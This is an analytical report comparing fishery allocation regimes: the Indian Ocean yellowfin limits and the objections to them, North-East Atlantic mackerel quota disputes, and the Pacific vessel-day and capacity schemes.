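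A small state can thus predictably obtain a limit without waiting for the allocation formula. But it has to build up a catch first, which rewards the same behaviour as other rules based on past fishing. The ten members caught only about 1,800 tonnes in 2024. Together they could catch 30,000 tonnes, over seven times the amount counted for them in the resolution, without crossing the threshold.

The resolution states that nothing in it shall "pre-empt or prejudice the future allocation of fishing opportunities". It also preserves the rights of coastal states that fish little yellowfin now but may want to develop a fishery. These clauses protect a government's legal position, but other provisions make the limits hard to replace. The total stays in place after 2028 unless the commission adopts another. If it does, the individual limits rise or fall in proportion, so they work as percentage shares.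 The eight limits carried over unchanged from 2021 also suggest that negotiators start from the previous table.

### Penalties for objecting

The 2021 objectors had kept fishing under older and looser plans at little cost to themselves. Resolution 26/01 imposes a cost through the members that accept it:

- They may not conclude, extend or renew a charter agreement with an objector. Under such agreements, one state's vessels fish on behalf of another.
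- They must avoid exporting vessels that target IOTC species to an objector, "to the extent possible".
- They may transfer part of their catch limits only to members that have not objected.

South Africa's draft would have banned vessel exports to objectors outright.

These rules are more practical than a fine because they do not depend on the objector's consent. However, a state that already has a large fleet of its own can object and keep fishing much as before, while a state that needs to charter or buy vessels to start a fishery has more to lose. The latter is more likely to be a poor coastal state without a catch record.

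### The letters from India, Somalia and Japan

India objected to the yellowfin limits on 16 July 2026. Its letter, in IOTC's *Objection de l’Inde aux résolutions CTOI 26/01 et 26/02* (2026), also rejected new limits on swordfish. India complained that its yellowfin limit was more than 6,000 tonnes below its 2024 catch, while most major fishing members had received limits above their own 2024 catches. India said it could find no transparent or scientific reason for the difference. It repeated its argument for protecting small-scale fishing and added that the limits must not become a precedent.

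India's comparison is partly right. The EU, the Maldives and Seychelles received more than they had caught in 2024, but Indonesia, Oman and Yemen received much less. India also had a catch history to protect, like the coastal states that defended theirs in Zanzibar. It based much of its case on its own recent catch and listed historical catches among the factors any allocation should recognize.

Somalia, which had a limit of 5,000 tonnes, made a different argument in a letter that IOTC circulated on 30 July, *Objection de la Somalie* (IOTC, 2026). It described its zone as the richest in yellowfin in the Indian Ocean and called its limit unscientific because the figure bore no relation to how much fish the zone could yield. It attributed the whole table to bargaining power. Somalia also argued that the penalties would discourage states from using their right to object, and would protect industrial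 fleets' historical advantages while developing states tried to build their own fleets.

The restoration of the 2021 limits supports Somalia's point about bargaining. Somalia's claim about the richness of its zone is harder to assess without reliable measurements. Somalia also wrote that its small-scale fishers already caught more than 5,000 tonnes of yellowfin. That is possible, but its total catch averaged only about 9,000 tonnes for 2022 to 2024, according to IOTC's budget tables, so yellowfin would have to make up more than half of that total. Somalia is reconstructing its catch data from 2017 onwards and expects some of its figures to rise.

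Japan replied to the objections on 24 August, in a letter circulated by IOTC (2026). It accepted that members have a right to object but asked them to consider how much others had conceded to reach a balanced result. It warned that letting members opt out of a measure afterwards would discourage compromise in future negotiations. Japan, whose own limit was almost twice its 2024 catch, did not name India or Somalia or respond to their complaints about how the commission had chosen the limits.

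### The 15 per cent clause

Under IOTC's founding agreement, a measure binds nobody if more than a third of the members object, which now means at least ten. Resolution 26/01 adds a stricter test. If the objectors' limits add up to 15 per cent of the total or more, the measure does not enter into force. The older plans would then continue. The threshold is:

0.15 × 436,867 = 65,530 tonnes

The clause presumably reassures members that they will not have to restrain their fleets while too many others stay outside the measure. It also gives members with large limits more power. The EU, with a limit of 73,078 tonnes, is the only member that could void the measure alone.

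India and Somalia together hold 30,000 tonnes, so further objections covering 35,530 tonnes would have been enough. The EU, Indonesia, Iran, the Maldives and Seychelles each hold at least that much, so an objection from any one of them would have sufficed. Sri Lanka holds 2,285 tonnes less than the amount needed.

South Africa's draft had set a threshold of 20 per cent and applied it to the objectors' catches, not their limits. Crossing it would have had a milder consequence, since the limits would still have applied in 2027. The change from catches to limits matters most for Oman, whose 2024 catch equalled about 20 per cent of the adopted total but whose limit is less than 6 per cent. If the 15 per cent test had counted catches, Oman could have voided the measure by itself. The final clause therefore gives little weight to an objection from Oman, although Oman could do the most damage of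 any objector.

### Oman's objection and the start date

The measure was due to take effect on 19 September 2026, according to IOTC (2026). India's objection gave the other members another 60 days to object and moved the date to 18 November. On 22 November Oman Observer's *Oman seeks review of Indian Ocean yellowfin tuna catch limits* (2026) reported that Oman had also lodged a formal objection.

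Oman's 25,000 tonnes would bring the objectors' limits to 55,000 tonnes, or 12.6 per cent of the total. The three known objections were therefore not enough to stop the measure, which should have entered into force for the other members on 18 November. IOTC appears not to have published a confirmation by early December. A further objection from Mauritius, whose limit was only 10,990 tonnes, would have voided the measure.

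The members had made several concessions to Oman, including a slow reduction to 25,000 tonnes and permission to register a second supply vessel, a ship that supports purse seiners, until the end of 2031. After the May session, FiskerForum quoted Xavier Leduc of Europêche as saying that the deal had brought key objectors back into the system. That still appears true of Iran and Madagascar, which are not known to have objected this time. But if Oman filed its objection in time, it remains under the 2019 plan and does not have to begin the reduction.

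If India and Oman kept fishing at their 2024 levels and every member that accepted the measure caught its full limit, the total catch would exceed 500,000 tonnes, even without counting Somalia's. The actual catch will probably be lower, because members such as the Maldives have been leaving much of their quota unused.

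## North-East Atlantic mackerel: agreement on the total but not on the shares

In the Indian Ocean, developing coastal states have led the opposition to dividing quotas by past catch. Rich states have been just as stubborn in the dispute over shares of North-East Atlantic mackerel, where the main parties are the EU, Norway, the United Kingdom, Iceland and the Faroe Islands. In every year from 2010 to 2025, the quotas that states set for themselves together exceeded the catch that scientists advised.

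Most of the mackerel catch comes from national waters (86 per cent in 2024), so the coastal parties, which also include Greenland, negotiate mainly among themselves. The North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission (NEAFC) manages fishing in international waters. Russia belongs to NEAFC but is not a coastal state for this stock.

### How the fish reached Iceland and Greenland

Mackerel spawn mainly west of the British Isles and in the Bay of Biscay, then swim north in summer to feed. After about 2007 the feeding fish spread much further north and west. The catch records in *Mackerel (Scomber scombrus) in subareas 1-8 and 14* (2025), a report by ICES, the scientific council that advises North Atlantic governments on fish stocks, show that the fleets responded quickly. In 2006 they took less than 10 per cent of their catch in the Norwegian Sea and around Iceland, the Faroes and Greenland, but by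 2014 they took almost half of it there.

Iceland caught 363 tonnes of mackerel in 2005 and 112,286 tonnes in 2008. Greenland's catch rose from 62 tonnes in 2011 to more than 78,000 in 2014. The Faroe Islands had fished mackerel on a modest scale for years but increased their catch fivefold in 2010.

| Catch, tonnes | 2006 | 2014 | 2024 | Share of 2006 catch | Share of 2024 catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
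| EU (without the UK) | 182,304 | 302,074 | 157,895 | 37.3% | 17.6% |
| Norway | 121,993 | 277,731 | 250,186 | 25.0% | 27.9% |
| United Kingdom | 103,050 | 287,866 | 225,562 | 21.1% | 25.1% |
| Russia | 33,580 | 116,433 | 84,526 | 6.9% | 9.4% |
| Faroe Islands | 12,067 | 150,236 | 72,163 | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| Iceland | 4,222 | 172,960 | 89,614 | 0.9% | 10.0% |
| Greenland | none | 78,581 | 14,789 | none | 1.6% |
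| Total, with discards and unallocated catch | 488,906 | 1,401,766 | 897,701 | | |

### Claims based on where the fish live

The EU and Norway based their claims on their long record in the fishery. Iceland replied that a large part of the stock now fed in its waters. If quotas had been divided by 2006 catches, Iceland would have received less than 1 per cent of the total.

Iceland's claim is based on what negotiators call zonal attachment, which gives each state a share according to how much of the stock lives in its waters, usually adjusted for how long the fish stay. The zone sizes proposed in the Indian Ocean talks are only a rough proxy for this. Mackerel scientists have better data, including an egg survey every three years and a trawl survey every summer.

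Even with better data, each state's share would depend on the season chosen, much as it depends on the choice of reference years under catch history. Suppose 40 per cent of a stock spends three months each summer in one state's waters and none of it is there for the rest of the year. A summer survey would support a claim to 40 per cent of the quota, but a year-round average would support only 10 per cent (40 × 3 ÷ 12). States with spawning grounds can also argue that there would be no fish to divide without those grounds.

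Catch records are a poor substitute for surveys of where the fish are, because where vessels fish also depends on where they have permission. The northern and western areas supplied 35 per cent of the catch in 2020 and 61 per cent in 2021. This was probably because Norwegian vessels lost access to UK waters after Brexit, since the fish are unlikely to have moved that far in a year.

A claim based on location also weakens if the fish leave. Icelandic vessels caught only 78 per cent of their national quota in 2024, according to figures in the Marine and Freshwater Research Institute's *Mackerel Scomber scombrus* (2025). This may mean that mackerel had become harder to find near Iceland. By then, however, Iceland had a catch record of almost two decades, so it could argue from past catch as well as from location, the argument it had used to enter the fishery.

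### Quotas that add up to more than the total

A state that rejects its share of this stock can announce its own quota. Norway and the Faroe Islands declared quotas outside the agreed total in 2009, and Iceland set itself 130,000 tonnes for 2010. From 2010 on, ICES lists the sum of what each party declared, including quota carried over from earlier years, instead of internationally agreed quotas.

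| Year | Scientific advice, tonnes | Agreed total recorded by ICES | Sum of declared quotas, tonnes | Quotas above advice | Catch, tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 349,000–456,000 | 458,000 | | | 634,794 |
| 2010 | 527,000–572,000 | none | 885,000 | 55% | 877,420 |
| 2014 | 927,000–1,011,000 | none | 1,392,000 | 38% | 1,401,766 |
| 2018 | 550,948 | none | 998,000 | 81% | 1,023,779 |
| 2021 | 852,284 | none | 1,199,103 | 41% | 1,082,656 |
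| 2022 | 794,920 | none | 1,188,227 | 49% | 1,046,702 |
| 2023 | 782,066 | none | 1,188,265 | 52% | 1,056,526 |
| 2024 | 739,386 | none | 990,582 | 34% | 897,701 |
| 2025 | 576,958 | none | 760,714 | 32% | 755,143 (forecast) |

Where ICES gave a range, the percentages use the top of it. Catches have exceeded the advice by an average of 39 per cent since 2010.

Even so, the coastal states have sometimes agreed on a total. World Fishing's *All ICES articles* includes a report that they set one for 2025 in line with the scientific advice. ICES nevertheless records no agreed total for that year, presumably because the national quotas did not have to fit inside it. If every party applies its own preferred percentage to the same total, the excess is easy to calculate:

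excess = sum of claimed percentages − 100%

In 2025 the declared quotas added up to 132 per cent of the catch scientists had advised. A government could accept their figure, set a quota it considered fair and still contribute to overfishing.

The quotas were also slow to fall when scientists advised lower catches. ICES cut its advised catch for 2018 by 36 per cent from the previous year, but the declared quotas fell by only 15 per cent.

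The parties tried to narrow the gap through partial deals, which could restrain only the states that signed them. Norway, the EU, Iceland and the Faroe Islands were still negotiating in late 2013, according to The Nordic Page's *Norway and the EU agree to continue talks in the mackerel negotiations* (2013). In March 2014, the EU, Norway and the Faroes agreed on shares without Iceland. IceNews' *Agreement reached for Northeast Atlantic mackerel quotas between Norway, Faroe Islands, UK* (2024) reports a later deal that left out both Iceland and the EU.

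Overfishing was probably not the only reason the stock declined. The researchers Espen Johnsen and Are Salthaug, quoted by FiskerForum, attribute the fall from 2013 to 2022 mainly to a shortage of young fish, though they add that fishing was heavier than ICES had recommended. Sigurjón Thórðarson, an Icelandic member of parliament and biologist, argues that ICES had long underestimated the stock. A 2025 review of the method raised the estimates of the stock's size, but it also raised the level that ICES considers safe, and the stock was still below that level.

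### The four-party deal of December 2025

For 2026, ICES advised a catch of no more than 174,357 tonnes, 70 per cent below its previous advice. The spawning stock had fallen below the level at which its ability to reproduce is at risk. WeAreAquaculture's *Looming mackerel crisis in North East Atlantic* reported that NEAFC's annual meeting in November 2025 ended without agreement on mackerel shares.

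On 15 December, the UK, Norway, Iceland and the Faroe Islands signed an agreement of their own. The UK Government's *Agreed Record of Fisheries Consultations* (2025) sets a total of 299,010 tonnes and gives each party's percentage share before and after transfers among the four. The quotas in tonnes are based on the shares after transfers.

| | Share before transfers | Share after transfers | Quota for 2026, tonnes (rounded) |
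|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 25.36% | 30.55% | 91,348 |
| Norway | 28.24% | 26.40% | 78,939 |
| Faroe Islands | 13.35% | 12.00% | 35,881 |
| Iceland | 12.50% | 10.50% | 31,396 |
| All four | 79.45% | 79.45% | 237,563 |
| Left for the EU, Greenland and Russia | 20.55% | 20.55% | 61,447 |

The four parties' quotas alone were 36 per cent above the catch scientists had advised for all fleets. The quotas also increased the four parties' combined share, which had been 71 per cent of the catch in 2024. To stay within the rest of the agreed total, the EU, Greenland and Russia would have had to reduce their combined share of the catch by more than a quarter.

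The agreement does not explain how the parties set the percentages. It says that evidence on the stock's distribution is needed "to establish a basis for quota shares" and calls for annual updates, so Norway and the UK now accept location as relevant. But Iceland's 10.5 per cent is also very close to its share of the 2024 catch. It is not possible to tell from the figures whether Iceland's share owed more to where the fish live or to the catch record it had built.

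### Why Iceland accepted a smaller share

Iceland's quota for 2026 was about three-quarters smaller than the 125,572 tonnes it had set itself for 2025. The combined total fell by about 61 per cent, so Iceland took a more than proportional cut. It probably accepted this because of the access to its neighbours' waters that the parties arranged in separate agreements signed on the same day.

The UK gained 5.19 percentage points of the total, or about 15,500 tonnes, from the other three. In return it let Norway catch 60 per cent of its mackerel quota in UK waters, according to the Scottish Government's *Management of shared fish stocks* (2025). The Faroe Islands may catch 35 per cent of their quota there, according to *Sameiginleg bókun um fiskveiðiviðræður milli Færeyja, Íslands, Noregs og Bretlands* (2026), published in Iceland's official gazette, Stjórnartíðindi. At the 2026 total, these rights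 covered about 47,400 tonnes for Norway and 12,600 tonnes for the Faroe Islands.

Iceland gave up two percentage points, about 6,000 tonnes. In 2026 it could fish 18,838 tonnes in Norwegian waters and 9,419 in Faroese waters, or 60 and 30 per cent of its quota, according to Stjórnartíðindi's *Reglugerð um veiðar íslenskra skipa á makríl* (2026). These catches count towards its quota, so Icelandic vessels could take up to 90 per cent of it in their neighbours' waters if mackerel were scarce at home. As a condition of access, Norway required them to offer 66 per cent of the fish they could catch in its waters through a Norwegian sales organization's auction.

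The access agreements depend on the shares staying as they are. Under the Norwegian Government's *Agreed Record of Fisheries Consultations between the Faroe Islands and Iceland* (2025), Iceland would risk its right to fish in Faroese waters if it changed its share. The deal comes closer than most quota tables to being self-enforcing in Cox's sense, because a party that went back to setting itself a larger quota could lose access to some of the best mackerel grounds.

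This bargain was possible because each party had something to trade besides quota. The UK and Norway could offer access to waters that others wanted to fish. A newcomer would have much less to offer if its waters held few fish or its neighbours had no need to fish there.

### The EU's protest and the four parties' defence

The European Commission, the EU's executive, complained that the four had reached their deal without consulting it. It said the deal put the stock at risk, harmed the EU fishing industry's legitimate interests and set a total 72 per cent above the advice, FiskerForum reported. Europêche objected that the deal excluded the EU from the allocation while the EU continued to follow ICES's advice, according to World Fishing.

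EU governments initially cut catch limits for the first half of 2026 by 70 per cent, according to WeAreAquaculture's *European fisheries ministers strike deal on 2026 catch limits*. The cut particularly affected Ireland, which had landed more mackerel than any other EU country in 2024. The EU then raised its quotas in March, as FiskerForum's *EU lifts mackerel quotas* (2026) reported. Before 2026, the EU had shown less restraint than its protest implied, since its own quotas contributed to the excessive combined quotas of those years.

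The four parties defended the deal by saying it would hold fishing by all the coastal states to about 107.5 per cent of the new total, compared with almost 118 per cent without it, according to World Fishing. They presented it as an interim measure and said they still wanted an agreement that included everyone. They also noted that the 299,010 tonnes matched one of ICES's catch scenarios.

That scenario was not ICES's advice. It applied the usual formula, which lowers fishing pressure in proportion to the size of the stock. ICES recommended a deeper cut because the stock was below the critical level, and aimed for an even chance of recovery above it by 2027. The difference in risk was smaller than the 72 per cent suggests:

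| Catch in 2026, tonnes | Chance that the stock is below the critical level in 2027 |
|---|---|
| none | 39% |
| 174,357 (advice) | 50% |
| 299,010 (four-party total) | 57% |
| 435,390 | 65% |

These figures give the four parties a reasonable case for avoiding a near-closure of the fishery. But the 57 per cent applies only if the whole catch stays within 299,010 tonnes, and the parties estimated that the coastal states' fleets alone would take about 321,000 tonnes, 84 per cent more than the scientists advised.

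### Russia's quota and the June 2026 measure

Russia set itself a quota of 67,548 tonnes for 2026. Together with the four parties' quotas, this came to about 305,000 tonnes, more than the 299,010-tonne total even before counting any catch by the EU or Greenland. If the forecast for the coastal states is right and Russia catches its full quota, the total catch for the year will be about 389,000 tonnes, more than twice the advised amount.

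In a statement reprinted in Perishable News' *The European Commission Welcomes NEAFC Measures on Mackerel* (2026), the European Commission said Russia's quota was 22.5 per cent of the total catch limit, almost five times Russia's share in 2004. In tonnes, the quota was 20 per cent below Russia's 2024 catch, but the overall limit had fallen much further. SeafoodSource's *North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission continues steps to address Russian mackerel fishing* noted that it was unclear which limit the European Commission meant, because NEAFC had never agreed on one. The 22.5 per cent figure is consistent with a limit of 299,010 tonnes, which the EU had condemned six months earlier.

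In June 2026, NEAFC's other members adopted an EU proposal to limit Russia's mackerel catch in international waters to 1,495 tonnes, half of one per cent of the four-party total. The EU regulation published by Inforlex (2026) calls this amount a stock protection reserve, a measure the December agreement had suggested for non-coastal states that fish the stock.

Russia objected to the measure, so it is enforced by the states that accept it, as with the Indian Ocean's penalties for objectors. Their vessels may not refuel vessels carrying Russian mackerel caught above the limit or take on fish from them. The EU, the UK and Iceland also apply the restrictions in their own waters and bar such vessels from their ports.

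The European Commission announced on 28 August that the measure had entered into force (The Brussels Times, *EU-led restrictions slash Russian mackerel catch limits in tough new crackdown*, 2026). The EU had applied it since 3 July and had already turned vessels away (Fish Focus, *NEAFC measures to curb unsustainable Russian mackerel fishing*, 2026). Norway, the Faroe Islands and Greenland had not joined the wider restrictions. Russian vessels also transfer fish at sea more than 100 times a year in the NEAFC area without proper monitoring, and the Commission wants to ban all such transfers there.

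Russia's share of the catch grew, and the Commission particularly blamed Russia for the state of the stock, but Russia's catch cannot account for all of the overfishing. In 2024 the total catch exceeded the advised amount by about 158,000 tonnes, almost twice Russia's entire catch.

### The advice for 2027

On 30 September 2026, ICES advised a catch of just under 352,000 tonnes for 2027, according to *North Atlantic Mackerel Catch Advice More Than Doubles* (Jonassen, 2026). *Industry welcomes mackerel stock increase* (Strong, 2026) gives the figure as 352,938 tonnes. Both describe the advice as a 102 per cent increase, but *Scientists advise cutting mackerel catch* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) describes it as an 11 per cent cut. The increase is probably measured from the previous advice, and the cut from what fleets were expected to catch in 2026. In that case the expected catch was about 396,000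 tonnes, close to the 389,000 that the four parties' forecast and Russia's quota imply.

Ian Gatt, who chairs a group of Scottish mackerel catchers and processors, told Strong that the improvement vindicated the total set for 2026, but the evidence for this is weak. ICES now puts the spawning stock at 3.2 million tonnes. A year earlier it had forecast 2.73 million for 2026 under the four-party total and 2.78 million with no fishing. The choice of total could hardly have made the estimate exceed both forecasts. The increase more probably reflects new data or more young fish than expected.

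The four parties had gained some support from Greenland, which joined them in June in asking ICES to test rules that would allow some fishing even when the stock was low (ICES, *Technical service regarding the impacts of different rebuilding Harvest Control Rules*, 2026). ICES agreed to do the work but said it would not change the main advice, because the request did not include all the managers of the stock. In December, the four had also asked ICES to model catches consistently 10, 20 or 30 per cent above its advice, so they evidently saw continued overshoot as a realistic possibility.

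*Retailers Warn Europe’s Fishing Industry to Stop Overfishing* (Sturgeon, 2026) reports that European supermarkets called in October for a long-term solution for mackerel and herring. The coastal states had planned to negotiate the 2027 total that month but appear not to have announced an agreement by early December. The four-party shares are due to last at least through 2028. If the parties keep them and set the 2027 total at the advised level, the EU, Greenland and Russia will have about 72,000 tonnes to divide, less than half of what the EU alone caught in 2024.

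## Pacific tuna: dividing vessel capacity and fishing days

The mackerel states argued over tonnes of fish, whereas two Pacific tuna regimes limit the means of catching fish. In the western Pacific, eight island states sell a limited number of fishing days in their waters, and in the eastern Pacific, the Inter-American Tropical Tuna Commission (IATTC) limits the total size of the fleet. Inspectors can check a vessel's size or position more easily than the contents of its hold. But a limit on vessels or days controls the total catch only while the catch per vessel or day stays about the same, a weakness that a limit on AI chips would share.

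### From vessels to fishing days

The eight states are the Federated States of Micronesia, Kiribati, the Marshall Islands, Nauru, Palau, Papua New Guinea, Solomon Islands and Tuvalu. They are called the Parties to the Nauru Agreement (PNA), after a 1982 treaty on managing the tuna they share. In the 1990s, under another treaty, the Palau Arrangement, they capped the number of purse seiners they would license, eventually at 205. They divided most of the places by flag among fleets that already fished there, such as those of Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the United States.

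The vessel cap was a form of grandfathering, and it left much of the bargaining power with the fleets. An owner with a place under the cap could choose which island states to buy access from, so those states had to compete on fees. Fleets without a place had to wait for one, and an island state that wanted its own vessels had to fit them under the cap. The cap also did not limit how many days each vessel fished.

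At the end of 2007 the islands began to replace it with the Vessel Day Scheme. A fleet now needed fishing days to work in an island's waters, and the islands held all of them.

### How the islands set, count and share the days

The current rules are in PNA's *Palau Arrangement for the Management of the Western Pacific Fishery as Amended* (2025). Each year the parties agree on the following year's total number of fishing days, taking scientific and economic advice into account. The scheme's stated objective is to help them maximize their net economic returns from the sustainable use of tuna. Scarcer days sell for more, so the parties have a commercial reason to keep the total low. Delegations to a fisheries commission rarely have such a reason, since a larger total usually means a larger quota for each of them.

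A fishing day is any day, or part of a day, that a licensed purse seiner spends in an island's zone outside port, unless the operator shows that the vessel did not fish. Searching for fish counts as fishing. Days lost to bad weather or breakdowns, or spent in transit with stowed gear, can qualify as non-fishing days, but the operator has to apply by the middle of the following month. Each vessel transmits its position at least hourly, and if it crosses a boundary, the islands split the day according to the time it spent in each zone.

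Longer vessels use up days faster:

| Vessel length | Days deducted for each day of fishing |
|---|---|
| Under 50 metres | 0.5 |
| 50 to 80 metres | 1 |
| Over 80 metres | 1.5 |

The islands divide the total fishing days among themselves by a confidential formula, which they update with the most recent data. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from the rules how much weight the formula gives to past fishing. But only the island parties receive days, so a Japanese vessel that fishes off Kiribati for 20 years does not earn Japan any. This avoids the dispute over catch attribution that has held up the Indian Ocean talks.

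An island may transfer any or all of its days to another island. Islands have until 31 January to report transfers for the previous year, so one that has used too many days can still obtain some from a neighbour. Transfers are useful because tuna move east across the region during El Niño years, and demand for days moves with them. Islands can also pool days for vessels to use in several zones. Unused days expire at the end of the year.

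An island that still exceeds its allowance loses days the following year. If the excess is under 100 days, it loses the same number. If the excess is 100 days or more, it loses 120 per cent of the excess, so going from 99 days over to 100 raises the loss from 99 days to 120.

A separate regional arrangement helps islands develop fleets. A vessel that qualifies through one island, its home party, can use that island's fishing days in the other islands' zones. An island without a long catch record can therefore offer an investor access to much of the region.

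### Prices, revenue and control of the waters

Each island sells its own days, mostly through bilateral deals with fleets, but the parties may agree on common rules for fees. They set a minimum price of US$5,000 a day in 2012 and raised it to $8,000 by 2015. Selling all of the roughly 45,000 days on offer each year at $8,000 would bring in about $360 million. The islands' combined revenue from the fishery rose from around $60 million in 2010 to around $500 million by the end of the decade, which implies many days sold for well above the minimum.

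Part of the increase came from high tuna prices in the early years rather than from the scheme. But the number of days grew far less than revenue did, so most of the gain came from charging more for access, not from allowing more fishing. The gain also went to states that owned few of the vessels, because a PNA member can earn money from its days without having a fleet.

The islands could do this mainly because most of the region's purse-seine catch comes from waters they control, so a fleet that refused to pay had nowhere comparable to fish. They also needed only one another's agreement. If the scheme had gone through a fisheries commission, the distant-water states would have had a say in a measure that raised their own costs.

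The Pacific island states also had practice in working together. The preface to *Navigating Pacific Fisheries*, a 2009 book edited by Hanich and Tsamenyi, describes their common minimum terms for foreign vessels and their shared monitoring system. Without this cooperation, a state might have been tempted to undercut its neighbours. The limit on days reduces that temptation, because a state that cuts its price still has only a fixed number of days to sell.

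In 2006 the secretariat of the Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission (WCPFC), the commission for the wider region, circulated a report by the British consultancy MRAG. The *Discussion Paper on Allocation Issues* advised that the commission's own allocation decisions must take account of legitimate measures in national zones and subregions, and gave the Palau Arrangement as an example.

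### High seas and more powerful vessels

The total covers only the islands' zones, so days fished on the high seas don't count against it. The islands can partly close this gap because most fleets that fish the high seas also want to fish in the islands' waters. The islands' annual meeting can set controls on high-seas fishing for fleets that operate under the scheme. From 2010, for example, the PNA's licence conditions barred vessels from two pockets of high seas surrounded by island zones.

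Elsewhere on the high seas, WCPFC still sets limits by flag state. Newcomers get very little. For 2026 the commission allowed El Salvador's purse seiners 29 days on the high seas and Ecuador's none, according to WCPFC's *Provisional Meeting Outcomes and Attachments* (2025). Both countries are cooperating non-members, a status that lasts only a year at a time. Another gap is within the islands' own jurisdiction, where time in archipelagic waters, the enclosed seas between the islands of states such as Papua New Guinea, does not use up any days.

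A more gradual problem is that a fishing day has become more productive. Vessels now carry better sonar, and their crews set out floating rafts that attract tuna. Buoys on the rafts report their position by satellite, and many also estimate how much fish is underneath. Fisheries managers call the result effort creep:

fishing pressure = number of days × catching power per day

Suppose the islands hold the total at 45,000 days while catching power grows by 2 per cent a year, a modest rate chosen for illustration. After ten years, the same number of days would put 22 per cent more pressure on the stock. To hold pressure steady, the islands would have to cut the total to about 36,900 days. Each island would have 18 per cent fewer days to sell, though each day should be worth more to a fleet.

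Deducting more days for longer vessels corrects for some of this, but only roughly. A vessel just over 80 metres must catch 50% more per day than an 80-metre vessel to get the same total catch from the same allowance. Owners therefore have a reason to build just under 80 metres and improve their vessels in ways other than length. PNA's rules require a yearly briefing on effort creep and oblige the parties to act if it harms the fishery, but do not specify how much creep should trigger action. The parties can restrict vessel capacity, the size of the wells that hold the fish, or the use of floating rafts.

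A more exact correction would weight each kind of fishing by what it catches. In an example from the 2006 report to WCPFC, a day of longlining would use 20 units of bigeye, 5 of yellowfin and none of skipjack, while a day of purse seining around floating rafts would use 5 units of bigeye, 5 of yellowfin and 10 of skipjack. The weights could keep up with changes in technology if managers revised them often enough, but every revision would change how much each fleet could catch, which would give states another set of numbers to negotiate.

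### Vessel capacity in the eastern Pacific

IATTC manages tuna in the eastern Pacific. In 2002 its members limited purse-seine capacity, which they measure by the volume of a vessel's fish wells. They set a target of 158,000 cubic metres for the fleet and created a register of authorized vessels. In general, an owner could add a vessel only to replace one of at least the same volume that had left the register.

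The starting point was therefore the fleet as it stood in June 2002. States with many vessels kept them, and the members did not first agree on each member's share of the target. This was easier than negotiating a formula, but the fleet was already larger than the target, and the rules did not require anyone to scrap the excess.

The members also reserved capacity for some coastal states that wanted to build fleets later, including Costa Rica, Nicaragua and Peru. Costa Rica's reserve was 9,364 cubic metres, about 6 per cent of the target. By setting these reserves, the members recognized that a coastal state could have a claim without having vessels. But the reserves were added to the existing fleet, so total capacity moved further from the target whenever a state used its reserve.

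Other claims arose when vessels changed flag, because the old and new flag states could both claim the capacity. Guatemala and Venezuela are among the states that have claimed additional or lost volume, and IATTC has had a working group on fleet capacity to consider such requests. These requests have been hard to settle, because granting one adds to a fleet that is already too large, while refusing it leaves a developing state with less than it believes the others owe it.

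By the late 2010s the fleet's capacity was about 260,000 cubic metres, about 65 per cent above the target. IATTC has had to protect the stocks by other means, mainly by barring each large purse seiner from the fishery for part of the year. From 2018 this closure lasted 72 days, so owners kept vessels that they could not use for a fifth of the year.

Part of the difference from the western Pacific is that the islands there allocate fishing days, while the IATTC limits vessel capacity. Fishing days expire, so the islands can offer fewer the following year. Capacity is harder to cut because a purse seiner lasts for decades and its owner has borrowed money to build it. Reducing the fleet means paying owners to leave or forcing them out, and IATTC members have not agreed to do either on the scale needed. The islands also earn money from the scarcity of fishing days, whereas IATTC members would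 mostly bear the cost of limiting capacity.

### The albacore decision of December 2025

Island states have less control over South Pacific albacore, a tuna that longliners catch for canning. About 40 per cent of the long-term catch comes from the high seas, so the islands cannot divide the fishery by themselves and have to negotiate in WCPFC. The commission has been considering how to share out the region's tuna since 2005.

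In July 2025, ministers of the Pacific Islands Forum Fisheries Agency (FFA), whose seventeen member states include Australia and New Zealand, endorsed an albacore allocation based on zones, according to Scoop's *Milestone Agreement On South Pacific Albacore Allocation Strengthens Regional Tuna Management*. The agreement binds each member south of the Equator to a limit in its own waters, according to PINA, a Pacific news association. It took more than two decades to negotiate, and the FFA wanted WCPFC to follow that December by dividing the total between national zones and the high seas (Scoop's *FFA Members Set Unified Position For Upcoming WCPFC*).

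The WCPFC did not do so. At their meeting in Manila, the members adopted a management procedure, a rule fixed in advance for calculating the total catch from the condition of the stock. They had failed to agree on one in 2024, and Carver reports that they agreed on this one only in the final hours. On allocation, they agreed to hold a workshop and to work on a measure to put the procedure into effect in 2026. RNZ (2025) reported that the commission's chair, Josie Tamate, called the decision a "necessary first step".

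China had wanted a higher catch limit but accepted the procedure the islands favoured. In return, it asked that past catch and effort count as "a key factor" when members later divided the fishing between national zones and the high seas, according to the reporter Ligaiula.

Hanich, the chair of the Indian Ocean talks, was in Manila and presented the decision to his own members as an example before they met in Perth. In IOTC's *TCAC Chair's Explanatory Memo* (2025), he credits the initiative to the small island states, which wanted to reduce fishing enough to make it profitable again. But according to his memo, WCPFC had only agreed to negotiate allocation. The decision is therefore good evidence that members of a divided commission can agree on how to calculate a total, but no evidence that they can agree on shares.

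### The search for shares in 2026

Tamate (2026) wrote in April that the next discussions would be about how to divide the total between the high seas and coastal states' zones. The members took this up in Wellington in June. WCPFC's *Chair’s Summary Report* (2026) records that the FFA proposed 75 per cent for the zones and 25 per cent for the high seas.

The FFA explained that the long-term catch had divided about 60 to 40. When it applied the ten criteria in the commission's treaty, it got about 82 to 18, and it offered 75 to 25 as a compromise. The management procedure later produced a total of 56,096 tonnes a year for 2027 to 2029, so the tonnages at stake are:

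| Basis for the split | National zones, tonnes | High seas, tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term catch (60/40) | 33,658 | 22,438 |
| FFA proposal (75/25) | 42,072 | 14,024 |
| FFA's application of the treaty criteria (82/18) | 45,999 | 10,097 |

The proposal would give high-seas fleets 37.5 per cent less than the long-term pattern would. Their loss compared with recent years would be greater, because the zones' share of the catch has declined over the past decade. Some members asked how the FFA had weighted the criteria and objected that it seemed to weight them equally. The FFA answered that its calculation illustrated its reasoning and was not a fixed formula. This answer was honest, but it did little to justify the number 75, since other weights would support a different one.

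Distant-water states could still fish part of the zones' 42,072 tonnes by buying access, as purse-seine fleets do from the PNA. The proposal would therefore shift income and control to the coastal states more than it would exclude foreign vessels. Even so, some members objected to crediting all catches in a zone to the coastal state, much as distant-water members had in the Indian Ocean.

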